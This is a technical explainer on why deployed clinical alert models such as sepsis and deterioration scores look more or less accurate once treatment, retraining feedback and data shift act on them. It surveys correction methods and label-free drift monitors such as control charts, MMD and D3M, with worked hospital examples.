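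Alerts can also add cases to the log if the sepsis criteria, like those of Wong and colleagues, require a culture and two doses of antibiotics. For example, a patient's kidneys may be failing because of dehydration, and nobody suspects an infection until an alert fires. A nurse then draws blood cultures, and a doctor orders antibiotics as a precaution. If the patient gets a second dose before the cultures come back negative, the log gains a case of sepsis that wouldn't have met the criteria without the alert, and the alert looks correct.

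The next table includes a scenario in which this happens to 72 of the 1,152 patients with false alerts, or one in sixteen.

| | True alerts in the log | Missed cases in the log | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without any effect of the alerts | 240 | 160 | 17.2% | 60% |
| Treatment prevents 72 cases | 168 | 160 | 12.1% | 51% |
| The same, and half of the missed cases go unrecorded | 168 | 80 | 12.1% | 68% |
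| Alerts create 72 diagnoses | 312 | 160 | 22.4% | 66% |
| Treatment prevents 72 cases and alerts create 72 | 240 | 160 | 17.2% | 60% |

The last row has the same figures as the first, but 72 of its "true" alerts went to patients without sepsis. A hospital can't rule out either effect just because its results look as expected.

The Epic Deterioration Index, a score for general deterioration in hospital patients, gives a clearer example of alerts creating events. According to the magazine The Hospitalist, it predicts a combined outcome, which is any of a rapid response team call, a transfer to intensive care, cardiac arrest or death. Some hospitals send the alert straight to the rapid response team, and if the team treats it as a call, the alert has produced the event it predicted. Using death alone as the outcome avoids this problem, since no order can create it, but treatment prompted by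 the alert can still prevent it.

The prevented cases matter most when a hospital uses the log to reset its threshold. Suppose the example hospital wants a PPV of about 17% and sees 12.1%. In the bell-curve model, raising the threshold by half a standard deviation would leave 612 alerts, which would include 161 of the 240 cases. If treatment again prevents 30% of the cases that trigger alerts, the log will show 113 true alerts among the 612, or 18.4%, so the higher threshold will seem to meet the target. But 79 patients who would develop sepsis without treatment will no longer trigger an alert. Treatment had been preventing about 24 of those cases, which will now occur.

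### Retraining on outcomes the model changed

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this problem a general mathematical form. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In ordinary machine learning, a model with parameters $\theta$ faces a fixed distribution of patients and outcomes. Here the distribution depends on the model, so they write it as $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. The error that counts is the average penalty $\ell$ on the data the model itself brings about:

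$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

The usual response to changed data is to retrain. Each new model is the best one for the outcomes the previous model produced. If retraining returns the same model, Perdomo and colleagues call that model performatively stable.

One of their examples can be adapted to a medical setting. Each patient has a single feature $X$, which is either 1 or −1. The model predicts a risk of $\frac{1}{2} + \theta X$, and the true risk is $\frac{1}{2} + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, where the last term is the model's influence on the outcome. Let $\mu$ be 0.3, so that without a model 80% of patients with $X = 1$ deteriorate and 20% of the others do. Let $\varepsilon$ be −0.5, as if staff moved their attention from patients with low scores to patients with high ones.

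A model trained on the original data has $\theta = 0.3$. Repeated retraining gives 0.15, then 0.225, then about 0.19, and eventually settles at $\mu/(1-\varepsilon) = 0.2$. The model with $\theta = 0.2$ predicts a 70% risk for patients with $X = 1$, and 70% of them do deteriorate. It is perfectly calibrated for a hospital that acts on its predictions, but it understates the 80% risk these patients would face if nobody acted.

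The model with $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or 0.15, has the lowest error, lower than the stable model's, even though it predicts 65% when the true risk becomes 72.5%. Its predictions are further from the true risk than the stable model's, but it changes staff behavior less, which leaves the outcomes closer to certain and easier to predict. A hospital is unlikely to want to let more high-risk patients deteriorate to make its model look better. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) draws a similar distinction between wanting a prediction to be accurate and wanting it to influence events, and notes that in medicine the aim is often to prevent what the model predicts.

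Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the penalty function is well behaved and small changes in the model cause sufficiently small changes in the outcomes. If any of their conditions fails, retraining may never converge. An alert threshold can violate the condition on outcomes, because a small change in the model can move a patient across the threshold and so change whether that patient gets a response.

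Suppose some patients have a 12% risk of sepsis without treatment, the cut-off is 10%, and treatment after an alert prevents 30% of cases. The log then shows a risk of 8.4% for these patients, so the retrained model stops flagging them. Without alerts, their risk returns to 12% and the next model flags them again, so retraining never produces a stable model for them. With these numbers, the cycle affects only patients with an untreated risk between 10% and about 14.3%. Patients with an untreated risk of 20% have a logged risk of 14% and keep triggering alerts, but their score now understates their untreated risk.

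The medical researchers Lenert, Matheny and Walsh had warned of the same loop in 2019, writing that prognostic models would become victims of their own success. Adam and colleagues (2020) and Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated hospitals that retrained their models on data those models had influenced, and found that the models lost accuracy. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) calls the danger "updating away useful signals". If early treatment protects patients with high lactate, for example, a retrained model may learn that high lactate is not very dangerous.

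They also compared observed readmissions at Vanderbilt University Medical Center with the number a risk model expected, from January 2018 to March 2022. The ratio of observed to expected readmissions may have been falling in the last year of that period. That could mean the hospital had become better at preventing readmissions or the model had become miscalibrated, and we can't tell which from the ratio alone.

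A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a patient with lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance. The patient doesn't get the machine and dies. After several years of such decisions, a retrained model predicts a 0% chance of survival for these patients, and better machines make no difference because these patients never receive them.

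Sepsis alerts could have a milder form of this effect. If nurses take the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is safe, they may check that patient later than they did before the software was introduced. Some infections would then progress to organ failure. The log would record these cases as misses, but not that the software had helped cause them.

### Correcting for the effect of treatment

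Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, first measured how much successful treatment could distort a model's results. They took a published model of patient deterioration and altered the patient records to simulate treatment. They randomly marked some flagged patients who had received no intervention as treated, with a probability called the intervention frequency. If a patient marked this way had deteriorated, they erased the bad outcome with a second probability, the intervention's effectiveness.

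As both probabilities approached 100%, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although neither the model nor its scores had changed. Even a good model can have an AUROC below 0.5 in this procedure because, with perfect treatment, the sickest patients no longer have bad outcomes, and many of the remaining events are in patients with lower scores.

The 0.24 is an extreme case, and the size of the drop depends on the model and the patients. In the bell-curve model of the example hospital, preventing 30% of the flagged cases lowers the AUROC only from 0.84 to 0.81, and preventing all of them lowers it to about 0.65. The PPV falls much more, by 30% in the first scenario and to zero in the second.

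Lenert and colleagues proposed adding the clinicians' intervention to the model as another predictor. Ansari and colleagues object that this can make the predictions worse. Doctors give antibiotics mainly to patients who look ill, so an ordinary model learns to associate antibiotics with higher risk. When an alert leads to antibiotics, the predicted risk rises while the true risk falls.

Their own method leaves the model alone and corrects its results. It assumes that the software affects patients only through its alerts, and that the alerts affect outcomes only through treatment. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the hospital's event rate that the alerts caused, which is negative if they prevented events. Then

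$$\text{true PPV} = \text{recorded PPV} - \frac{\Delta}{\text{alert rate}}$$

$$\text{true sensitivity} = 1 - \frac{\text{share of all patients with an event but no alert}}{\text{recorded event rate} - \Delta}$$

At the example hospital, $\Delta$ is −72/10,000, or −0.0072. The corrected PPV is 0.1207 + 0.0072/0.1392, or 17.2%, and the corrected sensitivity is 1 − 0.016/(0.0328 + 0.0072), or 60%. Under these assumptions, the outcomes of unflagged patients need no correction.

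The difficulty is to find $\Delta$. Ansari and colleagues calculate it from the share of patients treated before and after the alerts went live, $t_0$ and $t_1$, and the average effect of treatment on those who received it, $e_0$ and $e_1$:

$$\Delta = e_1 t_1 - e_0 t_0$$

Suppose the example hospital gave early antibiotics to 600 of 10,000 patients before the alerts and to 1,080 of 10,000 afterwards, and that treatment lowered the risk of sepsis by an average of 15 percentage points in both periods. Then $\Delta$ is −0.15 × 0.108 + 0.15 × 0.06, which is −0.0072.

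The hospital has to estimate those 15 points from its own records or from clinical trials. If it estimates 10 points instead, the corrected PPV is 15.5%, still closer to the truth than the recorded 12.1%. But treated patients are usually sicker than untreated ones, and if the hospital doesn't fully account for this, antibiotics may even seem to raise the risk. If they seem to raise it by 5 points, the corrected PPV would be 10.3%, farther from the truth than the recorded figure.

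If the error in the treatment effect is the same before and after launch, the error in PPV equals that error multiplied by the number of additional treatments per alert. With 480 additional treatments and 1,392 alerts at the example hospital, each percentage point of error in the treatment effect moves the PPV by about a third of a point. Ansari and colleagues note that the error in PPV nearly disappears if a treatment is already at capacity. For example, when the intensive care unit is full, alerts can change which patients are transferred there but not how many.

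They tested the correction on a million simulated patients assigned to 100 simulated clinicians. In some scenarios the alerts introduced a new treatment, and in others they increased the use of an existing one or arrived together with a new laboratory marker that also prompted treatment. When the share of treated patients rose by 16 percentage points, the recorded sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the recorded PPV by about 65%. The corrected figures were close to the true values in all the scenarios.

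This is good evidence that the formulas are right, but the test was easy. The simulated clinicians could see signs of illness that were missing from the model's inputs, but the researchers gave those signs no weight in treatment decisions. Real doctors rely on such signs all the time, which is why the effect of treatment is so hard to estimate from records.

The method has two further limits for sepsis alerts. It works for a single prediction per patient or stay, but Epic's software produces a new score every 15 minutes. It also needs an outcome whose definition doesn't include the treatment. If the definition of sepsis includes two doses of antibiotics, it makes little sense to ask how much antibiotics reduce sepsis. A hospital could use death or a laboratory measure of organ failure instead.

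Randomly withholding some alerts would give a direct answer without requiring an estimate of the treatment effect. Ansari and colleagues consider this hard to justify once clinicians rely on the software.

### Deaths after high scores at eleven hospitals

It is harder to establish how much alerts change outcomes. A study in *NEJM AI* in July 2026 examined 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals, before and after the hospitals began using the Epic Deterioration Index. When a patient's score rose above 60, into the highest category, the software alerted the rapid response team on their mobile devices. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the hospitals, reports that in-hospital mortality among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and that the odds of death fell by 18% after adjustment for the patients' risk.

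The share of high-risk patients who die is also the PPV of a high score for predicting death. The drop of about a fifth in this share may mean that the index was saving lives, but someone who judged the index by its PPV would conclude that it had become less accurate.

Part of the 4.5-percentage-point drop in the death rate came from differences between the patients. The adjusted 18% reduction in the odds of death would lower the rate from 23.1% to about 19.8%, a drop of roughly 3.3 points. That is a relative reduction of 14%, about half of the 30% in the running example. If alerts at the example hospital prevented 14% of flagged sepsis cases, its recorded PPV would be 14.8% and its recorded sensitivity 56%.

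Even the adjusted difference may overstate the alerts' effect. Rapid response calls rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of high-risk stays, or about 12 more per 100. If the additional calls alone explained the 3.3 fewer deaths per 100, more than one in four of those calls would have had to prevent a death. The rapid response team may also have reached other patients sooner, but something else probably contributed. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness and the alerts, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*.

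Other changes at the hospitals make the comparison still harder to interpret. AONL, the nursing leaders' association, reports in *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%* that the health system had also introduced a sepsis alert and a process for reviewing deaths. The health system was still installing its Epic record system in 2024 and was due to finish that October, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The new record system alone could have changed which patients scored above 60.

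Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports that the software sent no deterioration alert if a patient had set off a sepsis alert or had a rapid response call within the past six hours. Pennic writes that the study "proved" the benefit of the deterioration alerts, but that claim is too strong because so much else changed between the two periods compared.

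The alerts may also have changed who is in the high-risk group. If staff respond earlier to patients with middling scores, some of those patients will never score above 60. The patients who still do may be the ones who respond poorly to treatment, which would make the alerts look less effective than they are.

Comparing patients just above and just below a threshold avoids many of these problems, because the two groups have almost the same risk and are in the hospital at the same time, but only one of them triggers alerts. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used this method, called regression discontinuity, to study the same index in 9,938 patients in four general medicine units of one academic hospital in 2021 and 2022. The alerts, which prompted nurses and physicians to assess the patient together, lowered the share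 of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points.

In such a log, patients just above the threshold would have fewer recorded events than patients just below it. A hospital that didn't know about the treatment effect could conclude that the score ranked these patients in the wrong order. The estimate applies only near the threshold, though, and the outcome includes decisions by staff, so some of the reduction may have occurred because ward teams handled problems themselves instead of calling for help.

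Rapid response calls increased in New Jersey, where the alert went to the rapid response team. The combined outcome that includes such calls became less common in the four units, where the alert went to the patient's own nurses and physicians. Who answered the alert could therefore make the same index appear more accurate at one hospital and less accurate at the other.

Randomized evidence suggests that warning systems can substantially reduce deaths. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to work with or without a warning system based on nurses' notes and charting. The in-hospital death rate was 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it. A log from the units with the system would therefore show about 40% fewer deaths than if they had worked without it. The system is not a sepsis alert, so this figure can't be applied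 to the example hospital.

Results for warning scores in general are less encouraging. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of earlier reviews, finds mixed evidence on mortality, mostly from non-randomized studies. Randomized studies don't show a clear reduction in unplanned intensive care admissions either.

To help interpret a low PPV, a hospital can record what staff do after each alert, as Balcarcel and colleagues suggest. At the Duke hospitals where nurses ignored 86% of alerts, the alerts probably changed few outcomes, so a low PPV there would mostly reflect the score and the threshold. If staff respond to nearly every alert with an effective treatment, the same low PPV may mean that patients are benefiting, and raising the threshold could harm them.

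## Detecting shift before outcomes are known

Outcomes give a late warning that a threshold has stopped working. In a simulation from *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a monitor tracked the PPV of a model that predicts who will seek mental-health treatment. When outcomes arrived a month late, the monitor never signaled within 20 time steps. In a hospital, staff also fail to record some outcomes, and the alerts change others.

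A hospital knows on the same day how many alerts fired, what staff recorded about each patient and what scores the model gave. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes data monitoring, which compares recent inputs with earlier ones, from monitoring of the model's outputs, which can also work without outcomes. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch.

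### A monthly chart of the alert rate

The simplest monitor is a control chart, which Walter Shewhart developed for factories about a century ago. The hospital plots its alert rate every month and investigates if the rate is more than three standard errors from normal. The example hospital has about 1,667 admissions a month and a normal alert rate of 13.92%, so its limits are

$$0.1392 \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{0.1392 \times 0.8608}{1667}} = 0.1392 \pm 0.0254$$

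or 11.4% and 16.5%. The table shows how likely the chart is to signal after some of the changes in earlier sections.

| Change at the example hospital | Alert rate | Chance of a signal each month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| Base rate halves | 13.0% | 3% |
| Winter, after a log from April to September | 16.9% | 68% |
| All scores rise by a fifth of a standard deviation | 18.5% | 98% |
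| Flu wave: base rate halves, specificity falls to 78% | 22.8% | Almost 100% |

The chart detects the flu wave immediately. A weekly chart has wider limits (8.6% and 19.2%) because each week has only about 385 admissions, but it would still have a 95% chance of signaling in the first week.

Halving the base rate lowers the alert rate by only about one standard error, so the chart would take three years on average to signal, even though the PPV falls from 17.2% to 9.3% immediately.

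A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, is better at detecting small changes that last. Let $z_t$ be the number of standard errors by which the alert rate in month $t$ is below normal. The hospital starts with $C_0 = 0$, computes

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

every month, and investigates when $C_t$ exceeds 5. A second sum does the same for increases. Random ups and downs mostly cancel out, but the halved base rate adds about 1.13 − 0.5, or 0.63, a month. The chart would signal after eight or nine months on average, instead of three years.

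If the hospital knew its normal alert rate exactly, this chart would raise a false alarm about once every 39 years. But the hospital estimated that rate from 10,000 admissions, with a standard error of 0.35 percentage points. If the estimate is off by that much, the average time to a false alarm drops to about five years, because a very sensitive chart can detect errors in its own baseline.

A change in the alert rate doesn't reveal its cause, so it helps to chart missing data as well. When the Boston intensive care units replaced their record system, the share of patients with a heart rate under the old code would have dropped to zero. If triage nurses start ordering lactate for every fever, the share of patients tested rises from 10% to 40%, far outside the monthly limits of 7.8% and 12.2%. Charting either share requires no knowledge of the model.

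### From single inputs to whole patients

An input can change without going missing. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares all the recorded values of one input in two periods. For each value $x$, it takes the share of patients at or below $x$ in each period, written $F_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $F_{\text{new}}(x)$, and finds the largest gap:

$$D = \max_x |F_{\text{old}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x)|$$

At the usual 5% level, with $n$ old patients and $m$ new ones, a gap is significant if it exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{1/n + 1/m}$. For pulse, which staff record for everyone, the gap between one month of new data and the six-month log must exceed 3.6 percentage points. For lactate, with 1,000 tests in the log and 167 in the new month, it must exceed 11.4 points. If lactate readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 mmol/L, the analyzer that reads 0.3 mmol/L too high produces a gap of about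 12 points, so one month of data is barely enough to detect the error.

Tests that check each input separately can miss a change in how inputs combine. Suppose 20% of patients have a fever and 20% have a fast pulse, and these are mostly the same people. If the two signs later occur mostly in different people, each is still present in 20% of patients, but far fewer patients have both. *dashi* (2026), which presents software for describing shifts, warns that alerts on single variables miss such changes. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* reports a simulation of mental-health treatment in which tests on the model's three most important inputs found no significant change.

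Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole patients. It needs a similarity function $k$, which is close to 1 for two patients with nearly identical records and close to 0 for two very different ones. If $X$ and $X'$ are random patients from the old period and $W$ and $W'$ are random patients from the new one, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(X,X') + \mathbb{E}\,k(W,W') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,W)$$

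If the average similarity is 0.30 within each period and 0.25 between periods, the result is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.25, or 0.10. If the two periods have the same distribution, the result differs from zero only by chance.

The hospital can use a permutation test to find out how large a distance chance could produce. As Dolin and colleagues describe it, the hospital pools the patients from both periods, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and computes the distance again. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.012.

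MMD could detect the new combination of fever and pulse, but as the number of inputs grows, the test needs more patients to find the same change, because irrelevant variation in dozens of inputs can hide the change. The result also depends on the similarity function, which the hospital has to choose without looking at the data it wants to test.

### Testing the scores instead of the inputs

The model already reduces each patient's record to a score, so a hospital can compare new patients' scores with those of earlier patients. This takes fewer patients than comparing all the inputs, and it ignores changes that don't affect the score.

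Black-box shift estimation (BBSE) estimates the new base rate using only the model's outputs and its earlier error rates. For an alert that either fires or doesn't, this means solving the alert-rate formula for $\pi$. That calculation gave 2% under pure label shift and a badly wrong 22% in the flu wave.

Even under pure label shift, a month of alerts gives only a rough estimate of the base rate. Calculating the estimate divides any error in the alert rate by 0.48, the difference between the example hospital's sensitivity and false-alert rate, which roughly doubles the error. If the true base rate is 2%, a monthly estimate could be anywhere from below zero to 5.4%, a range that includes the old rate of 4%. Six months of data would narrow the margin of error from 3.4 to 1.4 percentage points. Using the full scores could also help, since the alert rate discards most of the information in them.

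### Seven hospitals in Toronto

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed hospital test of such a detector. The study used the records of 143,049 patients on the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals from January 2010 to August 2020. A neural network used 91 inputs, such as laboratory tests, transfusions and imaging reports, to predict every 24 hours whether a patient would die in the hospital within the next two weeks.

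To choose a detector, the researchers created artificial shifts by adding noise to the data or swapping inputs. They tried several ways of compressing the records and several statistical tests. The best combination took the outputs of a model trained on the reference patients, as in BBSE, and compared them using MMD.

They used it to compare two large groups of patients, such as those at academic and community hospitals, and to follow a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time. They chose 14 days because the average stay was just under two weeks and because this length balanced the number of cases against the speed of detection.

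| Comparison | Shift detected? |
|---|---|
| Men and women | No |
| Patients under 65 | Yes, and larger at younger ages |
| Admissions from nursing homes or acute care | Yes |
| Model from academic hospitals, used at community hospitals | No |
| Model from community hospitals, used at academic hospitals | Yes |
| Fewer BNP or D-dimer tests at one hospital | Yes |
| More sensitive troponin test at two hospitals | No |
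| COVID-19 period as a whole | No |
| COVID-19 in 14-day windows | Yes, in April 2020 |

The difference between hospital types depends on the direction, even though MMD gives the same distance either way, because the detector compares outputs from a model trained on one of the two groups, and each group produces a different model. When Subasri and colleagues moved a model from community to academic hospitals, its AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. For younger patients, AUROC rose by 0.07, but AUPRC, which averages PPV over all levels of sensitivity, fell by 0.26. The researchers suggest that nursing-home admissions, which were more common at the community hospitals, may help explain the shift.

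The choice of window affected whether the researchers detected a shift during the COVID-19 pandemic. They found none when they compared the whole period with earlier years, but with the 14-day window they found shifts that coincided with the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

The laboratory results are harder to interpret. Doctors at one hospital began to order fewer tests for BNP, a marker of heart strain, and D-dimer, a marker of blood clots, with one change starting in 2015 and the other in 2018. The detector found both changes, and each coincided with a loss of accuracy in some groups of patients. After the BNP change, the AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. After the D-dimer change, it fell by 0.16 for those with digestive diseases. Some of these groups were small, so the sizes of the drops are uncertain.

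In February 2015, two hospitals switched to a high-sensitivity troponin test, which can detect much smaller amounts of heart muscle damage. Dolin and colleagues list a new troponin test among their examples of data shift, but the Toronto detector found no shift, most likely because troponin was one of 91 inputs and had little influence on most patients' predicted risk. If so, the detector was correct to report no shift. But it would also have reported no shift if the predicted risks had stayed the same while a given troponin value came to mean something different, and then the result would be falsely reassuring.

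The study also used the detector's signals to decide when to update the model, which is a separate question from whether the signals were correct.

### New diagnosis codes in Boston

A shift measure is more useful if it changes along with the model's performance. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, looked for such a link in MIMIC-IV, a public database from the Boston hospital whose record-system change was described earlier. They used 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019, and 2.9% of these ended with the patient dying in the hospital.

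One study summarized each year's diagnoses, procedures and patient characteristics as a distribution, measured the distance between the distributions for each pair of years, and plotted the years so that similar ones lay close together. The years fell into two groups, 2008–2014 and 2015–2019.

They then trained a separate model for each of the 12 years to predict death, tested every model on every year, and drew a second map from the results. For one type of model, the map of sensitivity again split the years into two groups, 2008–2013 and 2014–2019. Models generally did best on years in the same group as their training year. The main cause was the 2015 switch from the ninth to the tenth version of the international diagnosis codes. The split appears slightly early on the second map because the database disguises dates, so an admission's assigned year can be off by one.

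The researchers tested whether the two groupings matched more closely than expected by chance. All the p-values were 0.02 or 0.03, except one of 0.08. These values overstate the evidence because the test treats any grouping of the 12 years as equally likely, while years that change gradually or at a single break tend to form two consecutive blocks. If the data split after 2014, performance could split at any of 11 points, and five of them would give a p-value below 0.05.

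The study is therefore good evidence that one large coding change affected both the data and the models, even after the researchers mapped the old and new codes to common categories, but it is weak evidence that a shift measure can generally predict a loss of performance. A hospital would also have known about the new codes years in advance.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

The size of a shift is a poor guide to the harm it does. Suppose the example hospital opens a maternity ward with 500 admissions a month, and none of these patients has sepsis or triggers an alert. The alert rate falls from 13.9% to 10.7%, which is below the chart's lower limit, and MMD would also find a large shift. Yet the hospital still gets 232 alerts a month, with the same sensitivity and PPV. When the base rate halved, the PPV fell by almost half, but the chart barely changed.

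A significant result becomes less informative as the samples grow, because the test detects smaller differences. With 10,000 admissions in each period, a gap of 1.9 percentage points between the cumulative distributions is significant on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and almost any two periods at a real hospital differ by that much on some input.

The same shift can also have causes that call for different responses. If fewer patients have a recorded lactate, the hospital may be admitting healthier people, or the link to the laboratory may have failed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show how much the cause matters when estimating performance without outcomes. Their example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. They made customers less active, simulated a data fault that recorded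 half of them as inactive, or did both. Then they estimated the model's F1 under different assumptions about the cause.

| Average error in estimated F1 | Assume no change in F1 | Assume the customers changed | Assume the recording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Data fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right. When the assumption was wrong, or when both changes happened together, assuming that F1 hadn't changed would have worked better than using the method. A hospital therefore has a strong reason to check its data feed before drawing any conclusion about its patients.

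### A monitor based on disagreement

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor called D3M, which is meant to signal only when performance is likely to fall. Many slightly different models can fit the same past data about equally well. If their predictions for the new patients also agree, the shift is probably harmless. If the predictions differ, the old data gave little guidance about such patients, and the model in use may be wrong about them.

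D3M works in three steps:

1. **Train.** The developers train a neural network whose last layer has a range of plausible weights instead of one fixed set. The average prediction is the model that staff use, and random draws from the range give thousands of alternative models.
2. **Calibrate.** They draw many samples of $m$ past patients that the network did not train on. For each sample, they find the alternative that disagrees most often with the main model.
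3. **Monitor.** They do the same for $m$ new patients. D3M signals if the disagreement is higher than in, say, 95% of the past samples.

If $\bar{y}_i$ is the main model's prediction for patient $i$ and $\hat{y}_i^{(k)}$ is the prediction of alternative $k$, the quantity in the last two steps is

$$\phi = \max_k \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}_i^{(k)} \neq \bar{y}_i\}$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 for each disagreement. If the worst alternative disagreed on at most 9% of patients in 95% of the past samples, and it disagrees on 14% of the new ones, D3M signals. It needs neither outcomes for the new patients nor, once it is running, the original training data.

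Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on more than 200,000 internal medicine patients from seven hospitals, with death within 14 days as the outcome and 200 patients in each sample. They trained the model on records from before 2018 and followed it in half-year steps until the end of 2021. The model's performance hardly fell, so a good monitor should have raised no alarm. D3M usually raised none, and it gave fewer false alarms than the methods they compared it with.

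To create a harmful shift, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. The model got clearly worse. All the methods detected this, which is unsurprising with such a large change in age, and D3M did about as well as the best of the others. D3M's advantage on the hospital data was that it raised fewer false alarms when the model was still working.

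The half-year steps may have made the harmless case look more stable than it was. In the Toronto study, the effect of COVID-19 was detectable in two-week windows but not over the whole period. The death rate in D3M's data rose from 3.5% in the second half of 2019 to 4.5% in the first half of 2020, and the six-month average could have hidden a few bad weeks.

D3M is also unreliable with few patients. On a public set of heart disease records, where the model was known to do worse at new hospitals, D3M detected the problem 38% of the time with 10 patients, 25% with 20, 69% with 50 and 99% with 200. Results with 50 patients varied widely between training runs. These figures include only runs in which D3M raised false alarms on at most 10% of samples without a shift. A hospital could run the same check before launch, but it would have to discard monitors that fail and train new ones.

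D3M also requires a model that developers can train like a neural network, with access to its inner layers. The second Epic sepsis model consists of decision trees and belongs to the vendor, so a hospital couldn't simply add D3M to it.

### Why no label-free test can detect a pure concept shift

Nguyen and colleagues prove that an idealized version of D3M detects harmful shifts, but the proof assumes that the correct answer for a given patient stays the same. No monitor of this kind can do without some such assumption. A label-free test is a calculation on the recorded features $X$, or on scores and alerts, which are themselves calculated from $X$. A pure concept shift changes only $P(Y \mid X)$, so the data that go into the test have the same distribution as before, and so does its result:

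$$P(\text{signal after the shift}) = P(\text{signal with no shift}) = \alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore has a 5% chance of detecting the shift, no matter how many patients it uses or how complex it is. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) likewise notes that methods for detecting concept shift in unlabeled data work only if the inputs change at the same time.

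If a hospital switched from Sepsis-3 to the quality-reporting definition of sepsis, the PPV would fall by at least half, but none of the alert-rate chart, MMD, BBSE or D3M would detect the change.

In practice, many concept shifts also change the inputs. For example, giving all surgical patients a drug that lowers fever changes their recorded temperatures and medication orders. In the Boston data, the risk associated with some diagnosis categories changed at the same time as their frequency. A hospital is more likely to detect such shifts if it monitors orders and treatments, even if the model doesn't use them.

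A hospital shouldn't wait until it detects a shift to check outcomes, though. Dolin and colleagues recommend testing for shifts first and testing the model's performance if one turns up, but their first stage includes a test for concept shift that uses outcomes. If a hospital saves effort by using only label-free tests at that stage, a pure concept shift will almost never lead to a performance check. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) suggests combining the model's predictions with a small number of known outcomes. According to the paper, purely label-free methods can guarantee a false-alarm rate only by making assumptions about the model's calibration, which is often what is in doubt.

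### False alarms from repeated testing

A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. A hospital that tests 60 inputs each month should expect an average of three false alarms, and if the inputs are independent, it has a 95% chance of at least one. The staff who investigate them may soon start to ignore the monitor, as nurses ignore a sepsis alert that fires too often.

Testing the same thing every day has a similar effect. From March 2019 to August 2020, the Toronto detector's 14-day window moved through more than 500 positions. Even if nothing had changed, a test at the 5% level would have signaled on about 27 days, and one at the 1% level on about five. Consecutive windows share 13 of their 14 days, so these false alarms would tend to cluster and could look like a shift lasting a week.

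For this reason, engineers describe a monitor by its average time to a false alarm and its average delay in detecting a real change. *KAISEN* (2026), which uses CUSUM charts to look for growing gaps in a model's performance between patient groups, reports both. The example hospital's monthly alert-rate chart would raise a false alarm about once every 370 months on average. Sixty such charts would together raise one about every six months, which is probably acceptable.

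For larger systems, Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of signals that are false. One of them uses e-values, which work like the winnings from a bet. A bettor starts with 1 dollar and repeatedly bets that the new data differ from the old. If nothing has changed, the bets are at best fair, so the chance that the money ever grows to 20 dollars is at most 5%, even if the hospital checks every day.

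With 60 inputs and a false discovery rate limited to 10%, flagging a single input requires an e-value of 600. If five inputs change together, an e-value of 120 for each is enough. This suits hospital data because a real change, such as a new laboratory system, usually affects several inputs at once, and the 10% limit holds even if the inputs are correlated.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) applied the betting idea to clinical notes drafted by AI, and doctors' edits to them, at the University of California, San Francisco. Vendors often change these drafting tools without announcing it. In a test on a known update in the rheumatology department, monitors that learned what to bet on as data arrived detected the change much sooner than fixed ones.

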